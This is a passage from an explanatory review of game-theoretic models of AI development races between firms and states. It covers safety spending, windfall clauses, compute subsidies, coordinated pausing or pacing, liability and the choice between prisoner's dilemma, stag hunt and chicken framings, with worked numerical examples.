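Stafford and colleagues also find that a closer race can be safer or more dangerous, depending on the laggard. A laggard that hates losing, and whose technology has a fair chance of working, will gamble on a version it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. A laggard that is too weak to win, or doesn't much mind losing, waits instead. Helping that laggard catch up raises the risk by giving it a reason to compete.

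*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager base this bargain on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also explain some of this restraint, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology.

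Paying the laggard with money instead of knowledge doesn't work without a court to enforce the deal. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead keeps growing, and once the laggard can no longer compete, the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when the two sides can't fully monitor each other.

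*The IAEA Solution* finds that when being first is worth a great deal, the bargain is possible only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't force the leader to offer anything, while one that is nearly level may prefer to race. This connects with the result about capable laggards, because a bargain that keeps the laggard strong enough to punish cheating also leaves it strong enough to race dangerously if the bargain fails. The model does not include spending on safety, so it can't show how large that danger is.

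### Sharing the prize

In the 2013 race, a windfall clause that makes the winner donate everything removes the danger. Bova and colleagues also work out what a partial promise does. Suppose the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and the firms consider a donation a fraction w as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w).

The numerator contains the part of the prize that the winner keeps, which is the only part the rivals still compete for. The denominator is what the whole prize is now worth to the winner, including the satisfaction it gets from the donated part.

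Two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 that know each other's capabilities can lower their effective enmity to 0.28 by promising half the prize to causes they like fairly well (w = 0.2). This cuts the disaster probability from 23 to 13 percent and raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.67, even though it must give away half the prize if it wins.

A firm might still hope that the others will sign while it keeps its own profits. Bova and colleagues avoid this by using an assurance contract, in which the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw when they later learn who is ahead, though this finding is less secure when leads are large. In the example, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more, which happens 56 percent of the time, would choose full safety without any clause, so it would rather withdraw and keep its money. Its withdrawal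 would be harmless because such a race is safe anyway. When the lead is only 0.3, the race is dangerous and the leader has good reason to stay, because it can expect 0.8 if both firms have promised everything and only 0.6 without a clause.

### Cheaper or dearer computing power

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race by changing the price of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys as much compute as it wants and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster that harms all of them.

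Three numbers determine how compute affects safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. The odds of safety, meaning the chance that a developer causes no disaster divided by the chance that it causes one, grow with safety compute raised to the power α. Each 1 percent of extra performance lowers these odds by about θ percent, so a high θ means that powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

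If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of safety change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of safety start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of no disaster. With θ = 2, doubling all compute reduces the odds to 6.4 to 1, or 86 percent. With θ = 0.5, it raises them to 10.7 to 1, or 91 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, because expensive compute then holds back performance more than safety.

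Nobody has measured θ for the systems that people worry about. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but they say that researchers know far less about how safety scales than about how performance does. Jensen and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about prices from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in whose model the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms. A regulator that wanted to use compute prices to improve safety would need to know about both the technology and the market.

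A subsidy to a single developer applies to all its compute, including what it spends on performance, so a small subsidy can make the race more dangerous. A sufficiently large one brings the disaster probability close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its subsidised compute for safety. The large subsidy works only if the developer wants performance only to win. If it also values a more powerful system for its own sake, it may keep increasing performance after its rivals have fallen behind.

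Jensen and colleagues find that whether a government with a limited budget should subsidise the most careful developer depends on what "careful" means. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer believes that safety is expensive while its rival thinks it is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to the first. If their beliefs differ only moderately, subsidising the first can be the wrong choice. If both agree about the cost of safety but one fears disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less fearful developer. Being ahead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, and its more fearful rival won't cut many corners to catch up.

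Jensen and colleagues used a program to find the equilibrium for many combinations of settings and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, so these claims are observed patterns rather than theorems. The condition on θ also has a clear mathematical reason behind it, which makes it more trustworthy than the advice about whom to subsidise.

### Firms that can wait and learn

The race models above treat disaster as final. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms in a product market where an unsafe AI does great harm, but the firm can then withdraw it. Each firm can deploy its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy it. Early deployment reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that deploys early also gains a larger share of the market, because early users supply data and find it hard to switch.

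This result agrees only partly with the race models. Competition can push both firms to deploy too early, even when they would earn more together by waiting. But if the two systems have similar flaws and private tests are unreliable, each firm would like its rival to deploy first and discover the problems, so fewer firms deploy early than would maximize their joint profits. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the market moves from too much early deployment to too little. When the chance is high enough, both firms wait, as they would if they coordinated.

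Similarity between the systems also makes a premature race more likely. Being first takes customers from a rival only if both systems are safe. If each has an 80 percent chance of being safe and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent. If they have the same flaws, that chance is 80 percent, so the head start is worth more. Sometimes a firm deploys early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

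Free-riding on a rival's mistakes makes sense only if there is a second period in which to use the lesson. Firms can still use the lesson after a chatbot gives bad medical advice, so competition may produce too little experimentation in such cases. A permanent loss of human control leaves no second period, so this part of the result gives no reason to expect firms to hold back in the races that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

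Choi and colleagues also separate the problem of competition from that of harm to the public. A single firm deploys at the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain two dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the damage. With two firms, this liability rule aligns their joint interest with the public's, but each firm still has a reason to deploy first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first and making the systems less similar. They favour direct regulation of risky deployments where governments can do neither.

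## Will rivals slow down on their own if they can see each other?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor did the same. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and asks why coordination is hard if the firms would all rather slow down together.

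In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier* then proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days, according to Gibson's (2026) *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

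Fudenberg and Koh's two papers suggest that AI companies are only sometimes in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. When the danger is low compared with the profits, a firm wants to race regardless of its rival. When the danger is higher, each firm wants to stop if the other does, and the difficulty is getting both to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which on the papers' account fits only the first case.

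### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again, and each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger is a transition risk, meaning that it comes from advancing to a new level of technology, not from having it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

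For example, suppose a firm's profit is

exp(0.3 × own − 0.2 × rival),

where "own" and "rival" are the years each firm has spent racing. The firm's own work raises its profit by 30 percent a year, and its rival's work lowers it by 20 percent a year. After t years the hazard rate is 0.05t, so it is 5 percent a year after one year and 10 percent after two.

If the firms had to stop together, they would choose to stop after two years. Racing side by side raises each firm's profit by only 10 percent a year, because the rival's progress cancels most of the gain. After two years, the hazard has also reached 10 percent a year, so continuing is no longer worth the risk. The cumulative hazard by then is 0.05 × 2²/2 = 0.1, which gives a disaster probability of 9.5 percent.

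In equilibrium the firms stop after six years. Each firm, deciding for itself, compares the hazard, which is 0.05t after t years, with the full 30 percent it gains from its own progress, and the two are equal at t = 6. By then the cumulative hazard is 0.9 and the probability of disaster is 59 percent. If the firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, this race is worth 13 percent less to each of them than never starting, while stopping together after two years would have been worth 10 percent more than never starting.

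Seeing each other doesn't help the firms at year two. If one stops then, its rival still gains 30 percent a year against a hazard of 10 percent, so the rival carries on to year six. The disaster probability stays at 59 percent, and the firm that stopped earns only 30 percent of the profit it would have earned by keeping up. Visibility does help at year six, because a firm that stops then knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes any further.

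Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always stops between two bounds. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it always believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm weighs its own gain against the hazard but ignores the profits it will lose as its rival keeps advancing. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced. Both bounds are six years in the example, because a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year however far its rival has advanced.

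The lower and upper bounds differ when a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable, as in a close fight for market share. With the settings from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the lower bound is 1.9 years and the upper bound is 3.5 years, which correspond to disaster probabilities of 44 and 78 percent. Even if one firm is assigned to stop first, both continue to the upper bound. Stopping at the lower bound would still be far from safe, because the firms ignore the public's losses.

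A more dangerous technology shortens the race. If the hazard in the six-year example grows twice as fast, the firms stop after three years and the disaster probability falls from 59 to 36 percent. This effect resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found, and it depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a state risk, which comes from having a technology and builds up with time. Stopping doesn't end a state risk, so a firm considers only how much further progress would add to it. A severe danger that no longer grows therefore gives firms no reason to stop. Firms that already live with a high risk also have less future profit to protect, so they go further.

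### When the news arrives late

A firm may not find out for months that its rival has stopped training larger models. Until it does, it keeps advancing, so the rival that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the news arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. The model also has equilibria in which the firms stop, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach one.

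In their numerical example, a firm's progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard rate is 1 per year, so a race leads to disaster after one year on average. Each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. If current profit is 1 a year, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never notices and keeps racing is worth 0.74.

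The longest average delay at which stopping first is still as good as racing forever is

(hazard − own gain + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × own gain),

which here is (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years. With a delay that long, the news has only one chance in sixteen of arriving before the disaster. That is enough, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than anything else on offer.

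Shorter delays still cause some harm. Each firm would rather stop second, since it can gain on its rival once the rival has stopped, so both keep going for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the delay is short, the expected overshoot, or how far the firms go past the point where they would stop with instant news, shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. In the example, if news takes a week on average, their formula puts the expected overshoot at no more than five months, which corresponds to a disaster probability of no more than 34 percent. If news takes a day on average, the limits are 15 days and 4 percent. The true figures could be much lower, but these limits suggest that even a week's delay may matter when a technology is this dangerous.

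### When a rival might never stop

The US Treasury objected to a slowdown by saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Racing to Ruin* formalizes this worry. In its model, each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees its rival do. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. The paper defines trust as the probability that a firm is rational, and both firms know that probability.

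Fudenberg and Koh find three zones. At low trust, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, they may either stop together at once or race forever. At high trust, it is worth stopping first and gambling that the rival will follow, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The boundaries depend on how fast news travels. For the example with a hazard rate of 1, their formulas give these values:

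| Average delay | Firms always race if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 3 months | 6% | 6% |

Faster news about a rival can keep firms racing. At a trust level of 8 percent, the firms can stop together if news of a rival's actions takes four years to arrive, but they always race if it takes one or two years. With a shorter delay, a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. When the delay falls to three months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, so stopping becomes worthwhile again.

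The firms need little trust in this example because racing is so deadly. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1 and the delay is two years, they race forever unless trust is above 38 percent, and the intermediate zone disappears.

A firm may also trust its rival enough to stop while disaster is still likely. If each firm is 50 percent likely to be rational, then three times out of four at least one of them never stops, and disaster follows even if the other stops immediately. To keep the probability of disaster below 10 percent, each firm must be about 95 percent likely to be rational. The Treasury's objection has some force even if American firms would gain by taking the chance, because a pause that leaves out one determined competitor does not prevent disaster in this model.

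### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Amodei proposes to slow the growth of capabilities without halting it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate g, which is a fraction of full speed. There is danger only when capabilities are above the threshold. This danger is a state risk, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

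Two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold can pace, which means that both advance at speed g and nobody runs any risk. Or they can race at full speed and leave the threshold behind. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α from its own progress at full speed and shrinks at rate β from its rival's. Joint pacing makes profits grow at g(α − β). Joint racing makes them grow at α − β, but exposes them to a hazard rate λ, which is constant in the simplest case. Pacing together is better than racing together if

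g(α − β) > (α − β) − λ, or λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.05, pacing is better once the hazard above the threshold exceeds 2.5 percent a year.

This alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. Suppose α = 0.15, β = 0.10, the hazard is 5 percent a year, the discount rate is 10 percent and current profit is 1 a year. Pacing together is then worth 13.3 to each firm, and racing together is worth 10. But if one firm promised to pace whatever the other did, the other could get 20 by racing alone. Pacing lasts only if each firm would respond to the other's racing by racing too, so that racing first earns 10 instead of 20.

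When capabilities are visible, a firm can respond that way immediately. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is then an equilibrium whenever it is worth at least as much as racing together, and that firms can sustain it without a contract or regulator.

However, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 7.5 percent a year in the example. A firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival pushes past the threshold anyway. A firm with a lead can gain some safety by slowing until its rival catches up, but it gives up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that does this and then resumes racing earns 1.5 percent less than one that never slows.

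The example therefore has three regions. Below 2.5 percent a year, firms that start tied at the threshold can't sustain pacing, because either can guarantee itself a higher payoff by racing. Between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 7.5 percent, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold would gain from slowing down briefly even if its rival never did.

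In the middle region, identical firms with identical technology can face very different risks. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the probability of disaster within ten years is zero if they pace and 39 percent if they race. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, which the theory doesn't predict. Public calls for pacing might therefore matter, even though they aren't binding. But firms would probably need to talk to each other to switch from racing to pacing, and Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic raised in June. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

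The firms also have to start early enough. If they are already above the threshold, they must wait for safety to catch up and face the danger while they wait. In the example with a 5 percent hazard, they are willing to pause for up to 4.6 years. If catching up would take longer, they race on, even under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh designed to support pacing.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries of the middle region fall from 2.5 and 7.5 percent to 1 and 3 percent, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less speed. This is a better reason to fund safety research than the models with risk compensation provide, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain if the hazard grows as the firms get further above the threshold,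 because the worst of the danger then lies in the future.

Cooperation may not be safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing at full speed beyond the threshold than by pacing. Profit-seeking firms that trusted each other completely might therefore prefer taking turns, and the public would bear part of the risk.

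### Capabilities that stay inside the company

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities produce profit, create danger and are visible to the rival. A firm that secretly breaks away from joint pacing can therefore build a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

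Applying their condition to the example (α = 0.15, β = 0.10, g = 0.5, discount rate 10 percent) gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 2.6% | 3 months |
| 3% | 16 months |
| 5% | 8 years |
| 7.5% or more | Any |

Hidden capabilities do the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. When the danger is greater, a secret lead is worth less because the firm that builds it is likely to lose everything in a disaster.

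The longer lags in the table look comfortable only because profits in the example change slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the lags would be one-tenth as long, and the range would shrink from between 3 months and 8 years to between about 10 days and 10 months. Lags would be closer to this shorter range in an industry where AI speeds up its own development.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having an embedded evaluator, such as the AI-testing nonprofit METR, follow a company's research from the inside. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace, and Anthropic committed to accepting them without waiting for its rivals. Disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short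 the lag is.

### A rival's strength and a rival's restraint

The case for openness seems to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which teams often take more risk when they can see one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can be safer than secrecy when luck plays a larger part in deciding the race. They expect small leads to decide the race when a technology improves on an existing one, and luck to matter more when researchers must still search many ideas for one that works.

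A calculation with their model shows how much the risk of disaster depends on luck and on the gap between the states. In this example, two states have an enmity of 1, and a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 73 percent chance of winning. If the states learn that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the disaster probability is 80 percent. If they learn that one is ahead by 0.5, the leader chooses 0.49 and the laggard 0.13, and the disaster probability falls to 58 percent. If luck matters so much that a lead of 0.1 gives only a 55 percent chance of winning, equally capable states choose full safety.

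Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb as an example. The United States kept going partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Knowing that the rival was weak might therefore have slowed the race.

These results don't conflict, because knowing how strong a rival is differs from knowing whether it is holding back. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as in the 2013 race, each state chooses its safety level only once, so a state that learns its rival's strength learns only how hard it must compete. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms already know each other's strength while they race. Each needs to see whether the other has stopped, because a firm has a reason to stop if its rival will notice and do the same.

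*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is consistent with this distinction, even though the firms in it watch each other's capabilities. Capability in that model is the total of past progress, so a rival that is further along than expected must have exceeded the pace. The firms therefore use information about strength as evidence of restraint.

An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company has kept to an agreed pace without publishing how strong its systems are. Rivals would then know whether to go on cooperating, but would not learn that they were close enough for a small cut in safety to decide the race. This might be hard in practice, because companies can infer a lot about one another from released products. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models lets a firm cut safety to gain speed at a given level of capability, and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't respond to one another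 over time, so none of these models can show how much such an arrangement would reduce the risk.

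## Does a worse catastrophe stop anyone from racing?

Whether a worse catastrophe stops developers from racing depends on what their restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms stop racing once the hazard is high enough. Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about states in *The Suicide Region*, where a larger catastrophe does not make them deploy AGI any later.

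### How the loss cancels out

Tan imagines two states, such as the United States and China, that can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Deployment costs I, and a safe AGI is worth V to the leader. It is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the states wait, because they use the time for safety research. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

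leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader's payoff exceeds the follower's by πV − I. D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so a state prefers leading to following whenever V exceeds I/π.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 20. A state prefers to lead once V passes 1.25, but leading has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At V = 3, the leader expects −2.6 and the follower −4. If D doubles to 40, they expect −6.6 and −8, so leading is still better by 1.4.

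Both states would get 0 if neither deployed, but neither can count on the other to wait. Suppose they plan to hold off until V reaches 6.25. On that day the leader breaks even and the follower expects −4, so each wants to deploy a day earlier to avoid being the follower. Knowing this, each wants to deploy a day before that, and so on back to the day when V is 1.25, where leading no longer has an advantage.

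This reasoning assumes that the rival can deploy almost immediately, so that one more day of waiting adds almost no safety. Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and that safety research in that year raises π from 0.8 to 0.9. At V = 3 and D = 20, the state expects to lose 2 if it lets the rival deploy next year and 2.6 if it deploys now, so it waits. If D is only 10, it expects to lose 1 by waiting and 0.6 by deploying now, so it deploys. A larger disaster therefore does deter a state from racing when waiting makes deployment safer. Tan accepts that a leader can be careful if it knows its rival is far behind, but warns that a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

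Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not stop the race because it only raises the states' estimate of D. But it could also lower their estimate of π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize V would have to exceed 2, rather than 1.25, for a state to prefer to lead. That would stop a race for a prize of 1.5 but not for a prize of 3. The cancellation of D therefore doesn't prove that warning shots always fail, though they may fail when the prize is enormous.

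### Making the leader pay

Tan's main remedy is a private liability that falls on the leader alone. If an unsafe deployment costs the leader an extra amount K, a state prefers to lead only once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)K) / π.

In the example, setting K equal to D raises this threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, which eliminates the suicide region. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 11.25, and making the leader wait that long requires K = 2D. The liability has to cover both losses because the leader's own loss no longer affects its decision. An ordinary fine would cover only the rival's loss, since the leader would already bear its own. The first version of the paper has a different formula, under which a winner-takes-all race would need no liability. This appears to be an algebra error, because the payoffs in that version also require K to be at least D.

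Nobody could collect a fine after human extinction, so Tan proposes that the leader deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. A certain forfeit can be smaller than one that depends on a disaster. In the example, a certain forfeit of 8 has the same effect as a forfeit of 40 that depends on a disaster. Tan concedes that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents. In a race between superpowers, there is also no authority that could make them pay. The alternative is to share the prize, but in the example both states would wait as long as the planner would only if the follower were guaranteed 44 percent of it.

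### Why the 2013 model gives a different answer

In the 2013 race, a worse disaster lowers enmity, so teams take more care. Suppose winning safely is worth W, losing to a safe rival is worth L, and a disaster is worth −D. To put these on the model's scale, where a safe win is 1 and a disaster is 0, add D to each and divide by W + D. A rival's safe win is then worth (L + D)/(W + D). The model defines this as 1 − e, so

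e = (W − L) / (W + D).

The table shows the effect of a larger D when W = 1 and L = 0, with two teams, public information and µ = 2.

| D | Enmity | Disaster probability | Expected loss from disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.44 |

As the damage D from a disaster rises, the probability of disaster falls. The expected loss, which is D times that probability, still grows, but it levels off at 0.5, half the value of winning. A larger D therefore deters the teams only enough to keep their own expected loss from rising past that limit.

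A team that slows down in this race makes its own AI less dangerous, so the size of the disaster affects its choice. In Tan's race, a state chooses only whether to deploy before its rival, and the danger is the same either way.

A state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's may see restraint as the more dangerous choice. A larger disaster then gives it more reason to hurry, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example with D = 20, a state that gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both states could reason this way, though at least one would be wrong about whose AI is safer.

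### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken?

Much of the debate about racing is over which of three simple games it resembles. One hypothetical race between two states can produce all three. A win without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, a disaster is worth −D to both, and if both pause, each gets 0. A state that races alone always wins, with a 10 percent chance of disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

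With D = 4, and a 10 percent chance of disaster whether one state races or both do, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −1.3, 0.5 |
| **Race** | 0.5, −1.3 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would prefer to pause together.

Raising D to 19 turns it into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone:

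| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −2.8, −1.0 |
| **Race** | −1.0, −2.8 | −1.9, −1.9 |

Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. This happens once D exceeds 9, the point at which the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of disaster equals the expected gain from a 90 percent chance of a safe win. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent, D would have to exceed 99.

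Now return to D = 4, but suppose that the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent when both states race. The result is chicken, named after two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −1.3, 0.5 |
| **Race** | 0.5, −1.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |

Each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so in each of the two stable outcomes, one state races and the other pauses.

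Tan's cancellation occurs in the first two games. In both, racing against a rival that races is better than pausing by 0.9, however large D is, because pausing leaves the chance of disaster at 10 percent. In chicken, pausing cuts that chance from 50 to 10 percent, so the size of the disaster matters. With D = 19 and the same 50 percent risk from a joint race, pausing would be best whatever the rival did.

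### What the published models find

Writers often assign these labels without any such numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Two models of races between states instead show where one game turns into another.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

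(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if c is larger. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The dividing line is then c = 2. Despite the study's title, its model contains both games, and Abraham and colleagues don't estimate which one the United States and China are in.

Another version of the model has many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.1 in every round before it arrives. If the countries stick to one strategy throughout, joint restraint can last only if c exceeds 2.9, up from 2. Small commercial rewards for speed can therefore matter a lot if AGI is still many rounds away.

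In both versions the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it gives a country no reason to hold back when its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

Roussel and colleagues find more room for restraint. In their model, pausing instead of racing at a safety level of 0.85 costs a state 0.15 of capability relative to a racing rival. A logistic contest, an S-shaped rule for turning a lead into a chance of winning, gives a state that is ahead by Δ a winning chance of

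1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures technological uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable but paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. If the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Cost of catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | States equally capable | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
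| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Two equally capable states both race if the cost of a disaster is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

The upper boundary exists because a paused state can still win. Against an equally capable racer it wins 18 percent of the time, and always safely, so pausing lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to 12 percent. A pause that leaves a state able to win is more like very careful development than a moratorium. If a paused state could never win against a racer, pausing alone would not reduce the danger, and no catastrophe, however bad, would make a state pause while its rival raced. The game could still be a stag hunt under that assumption, so the model supports a mutual moratorium better than a unilateral one.

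Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see the catastrophe as worse. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against geopolitical supremacy, which is the comparison that matters in the model.

### The case for racing, and the replies

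Supporters of racing fear that a hostile state will use AGI to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument before criticising it. AGI may be feasible soon, and whoever controls it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. An authoritarian state could use that advantage to make its rule permanent, and rivals are already racing or soon will be. Supporters add that safe AGI would bring huge benefits, and that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

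Fear of domination lowers L, the value a state places on losing. With W = 1 and D = 9, enmity is 0.1 if L is 0 and 0.5 if L is −4. If a state considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction, L equals −D and enmity is 1, however large the catastrophe. A state that holds this view takes as much risk in the 2013 race as one that sees no harm in disaster beyond failing to win.

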